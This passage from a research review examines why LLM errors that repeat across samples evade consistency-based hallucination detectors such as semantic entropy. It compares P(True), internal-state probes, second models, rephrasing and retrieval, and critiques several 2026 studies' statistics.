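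| Average token log-probability | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 0.886 | 0.749 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model's states | 0.922 | 0.828 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost automatically from selecting the errors for agreement. Nearly all of these errors have zero entropy, so at best they tie with correct answers that also have zero entropy. If 92% of the correct answers had zero entropy, the AUROC would be 0.46. The drops for P(True) and the probes are more informative because those detectors do not measure agreement.

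*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) examines this circularity. The researchers took three answers per question from four models and split the wrong answers into repeated errors, where at least two of the three agreed, and varying errors. The AUROC of a simple disagreement score was 0.35 to 0.46 lower on repeated errors than on varying ones. When they instead scored differences in wording across the full responses, the gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29.

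Two of the models were diffusion models, which start with masked text and fill it in over many steps. For these, Darshan and colleagues also built a detector that used only the model's confidence while it filled in a single answer. Repeated errors were still harder to detect than other errors, although the gap was statistically significant on every dataset for only one of the two models. The detector's AUROC on repeated errors was 0.60 to 0.79, so they are not inherently undetectable.

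The share of errors that repeat also depends on the model. It was 59% to 77% for three of the models, but only 16% to 30% for the fourth, Dream.

### Two possible causes

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Qwen3 8B and 32B can answer with or without a reasoning trace, using the same parameters, and each answered 1,171 problems eight times in both modes. If a problem has n wrong answers and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

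C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If three wrong answers are 12 and two are 15, C is (6 + 2)/20 = 0.40.

Reasoning raised the average of C in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, typically by about 0.13. For the 32B model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. C rose in all nine combinations that had enough of these problems. This is good evidence that reasoning itself raises C, at least in this model family. However, reasoning reduced the share of problems where fewer than half the answers were correct, from 37% to 14%. A reasoning model can therefore make fewer self-consistent errors overall, even though its remaining errors are more likely to repeat.

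Training may also reinforce false statements. Reinforcement learning often rewards a response only for its final answer. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this and then answers correctly, the reward makes the whole trace more likely, including the false statement. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) measured this effect in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. They trained six models on trivia and on questions about articles and short books. They extracted false statements from traces that ended in correct answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as one option.

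After training on a false statement, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements from questions outside the training data, the increase was 0.17 points. Training reinforced statements that the model had retracted as strongly as the others. The effect was generally larger on harder questions, possibly because the training method compares each response with others to the same question. In a group of eight, a single correct response scores 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average, but if six are correct, each scores 0.6 above it.

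The comparison with untrained questions rules out a general effect of training, and the false statements became more probable immediately after the models trained on them. But the two groups differ in more than the reward, because the models trained on only one group's questions. False statements from wrong answers to the same training questions would be a closer control. Atmakuru and Goyal measured multiple-choice recall rather than agreement between free answers, so it is unclear how many self-consistent errors arise this way.

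### False claims that follow other false claims

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long responses and concluded that bigger models are less reliable because their mistakes compound faster. The study measures the relative increase in the rate of false claims from the start of a response to its end. The table gives results for one set of open-ended questions, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

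| Qwen3 model | False claims at the start | Relative increase | False claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% |

The largest model made the fewest false claims at both the start and the end of a response. Its relative increase was large partly because its starting rate was low. In percentage points, the rate rose by 9 for the smallest model, 23 for the 4B model and 17 for the largest. The data therefore support the claim that bigger models become less accurate at a faster relative rate within a response, but not the broader claim that they are less reliable.

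To test for a cause, Chakrabarti compared each model's token probabilities with those of a larger reference model. The gap for a candidate token x is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x),

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O the reference model's. At points where the two models diverged sharply, the experiment reduced the variance of δ while holding its average constant. The rate of false claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% in six models. Increasing the variance gave little or no benefit in four of them, so the gain probably did not come from merely disturbing the text. The reductions are likely somewhat too large, because they come from the best setting for each model, chosen after the results were known.

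A second experiment changed only the text between two consecutive false claims. For Qwen3 8B, the second false claim disappeared in 33% to 39% of cases. But every original response in this test had a false claim in that position, so an ordinary rerun would also have removed some. It might have removed at least as many, because in Qwen3 8B responses that mixed true and false claims, a false claim followed another only 50% of the time.

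Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy on individual claims, using the stance entropy described earlier with 25 other responses. For Qwen3 8B, the first claim in a run of false claims had an average entropy of 0.255, compared with 0.167 for later claims in the run. Chakrabarti concludes that the detector cannot detect the later claims.

This test included only false claims. Entropy might also fall for true claims later in a response, and the detector would then separate true claims from false ones as well as before. Low entropy also does not necessarily mean that the samples repeat the error, since nearly all of them may contradict or omit the claim. If one of 25 responses entails a claim and the rest do not mention it, the entropy is 0.17, almost exactly the average for the later claims. An invented detail that depends on an earlier invention could easily produce this pattern, and SelfCheckGPT's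 prompting version would flag the detail. Chakrabarti describes an implementation of that version but gives no results for it.

### Whether self-evaluation catches repeated errors

The limit argument does not apply directly to P(True), which comes from a different prompt. A model could name Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample and still give "True" a low probability when asked whether that answer is correct. But the gap in knowledge behind the wrong answer may also affect the judgement.

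In Tan and colleagues' tests, AUROC on self-consistent errors fell by 0.12 for P(True) and by 0.42 for semantic entropy. P(True) stayed above 0.5 in all eight combinations of model and dataset, though in one it reached only 0.529. Self-evaluation therefore catches some repeated errors, but fewer than inconsistent ones. The version of P(True) that lists the model's other samples may do worse on repeated errors, because the list would contain the same wrong answer several times.

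Two smaller comparisons differ on which signal is better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. Six of the two models' 17 errors appeared in all three additional samples. In a second prompt, they asked each model for the probability that its answer was true. These probabilities had AUROCs of 0.920 and 0.959, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. The figures are imprecise because there were so few errors.

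Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared agreement and P(True) for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, and P(True) had a correlation of 0.19. Combining both with stated confidence improved calibration, but the correlation was 0.30, no better than agreement alone. The differences between these correlations are well within the margin of error.

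In Mehta's agent tests, combining consistency with stated confidence did not improve on consistency alone, even though the two were only weakly correlated. This was because stated confidence performed near or below chance.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models whose judgements agreed more with their own answers were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes, after adjusting for their medical benchmark scores. Within a single model, however, this agreement did not predict which medical concepts were vulnerable, so it would not help to locate an error.

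### What new information adds and costs

Farquhar and colleagues aimed semantic entropy only at confabulations, which vary from sample to sample. This is a fair defence of their claims against the limit argument, but it also means that low entropy is not evidence of truth. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) makes a similar distinction and argues that the harms differ, since an error that changes with the prompt hides the model's uncertainty, while a persistent one spreads misinformation.

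When a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, rephrasing the question can produce a different answer. In the prime-number example, the model answered correctly when asked whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and itself. The method in *SAC3* has a model rephrase the question in several ways, checks that the versions mean the same, and compares the answers. It also puts the original and rephrased questions to a second model. On two sets of open questions, the full method's AUROC was 13.8 and 6.7 points higher than that of ordinary consistency checking.

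Its AUROC of 99.4 on prime numbers is less impressive because every number in that test was prime and every false answer was "No", so a detector that always rejected "No" would have scored 100. Rephrasing can also fall far short, since most errors on the financial questions persisted when the question was changed. For multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options is an easy alternative. When Ding shuffled them for GPT-4.1 mini, the model's most common answer kept the same content in only 35% of cases, which suggests that some of its agreement came from the position of the options.

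A second model adds information only if it makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. The errors of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 overlapped much more on the financial questions. Both were wrong on 282 of 4,264 items, about six times as many as if their errors were independent, and both were consistently wrong on 159. Part of this excess is due to hard questions, which any model is more likely to get wrong.

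Ding's comparison addresses that problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 such questions (71%), while their general preferences for certain options would produce a match only 38% of the time. Models from different companies can therefore also agree on a wrong answer.

Still, a second model usually helps. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, it raised the best achievable AUROC even when it was weaker than the model being checked. To save money, they consult it only when the first model's samples are moderately consistent. But this skips the second model whenever the samples agree strongly, so the method accepts repeated errors that only outside information could expose.

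Tan and colleagues' method feeds the answer into a second model and trains a probe on that model's internal states. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers on SciQ, a probe on Qwen's own states had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone reached 0.874, and combining the two reached 0.879, so nearly all of the gain came from the larger model. A probe on the second model alone needs only the text of the answer, so it could check a black-box model.

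These methods have very different requirements. Tan and colleagues estimate that comparing samples from two models takes 10 to 20 additional generations per question. Their own method takes one pass through the second model, but it requires labelled answers for training and white-box access to that model. Retrieved evidence is the most direct way to catch errors that repeat across samples, as when a Wikipedia paragraph replaced SelfCheckGPT's samples, but it requires a search and a reliable source that covers the claim.

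### What repeated errors do to step scores

If the model in the pens problem wrote 96 − 15 = 71 in every sample, free and prefix resampling would support all three steps, and a detector with a threshold would report no error. A detector that always names the most suspect step would do worse, because it might pick a correct step that the model phrases in several ways. A repeated error leads to a missed warning when the detector judges a whole answer, but in localisation it can also send the reader to the wrong line.

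Knowing the correct answer does not fully solve this. Every completion, even one that starts from the correct first step, would repeat the slip in the next step and fail to reach 9. The hard score would therefore mark step 1 as the first error. Asking "What is 96 − 15?" separately could still reveal the slip if the surrounding text caused it, but not if the model also gets the subtraction wrong in isolation.

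Responses can reach the same final answer through different steps. In the prime-number example, two of the three responses claimed that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13, while the third claimed 7 and 19. Comparing these reasons would have revealed a disagreement that was not visible in the final answers. Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong final answers more alike, but this does not show that the first errors in those traces are equally alike.

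Repeated errors also affect which responses to check when only some can be checked. Wen and colleagues had a stronger model examine steps only in low-agreement responses, which leaves errors in high-agreement responses undetected. Also checking a random sample of high-agreement responses would show roughly how many errors remain in them. A check of 200 would find about 12 errors at the 5.8% error rate of the consistent financial answers.
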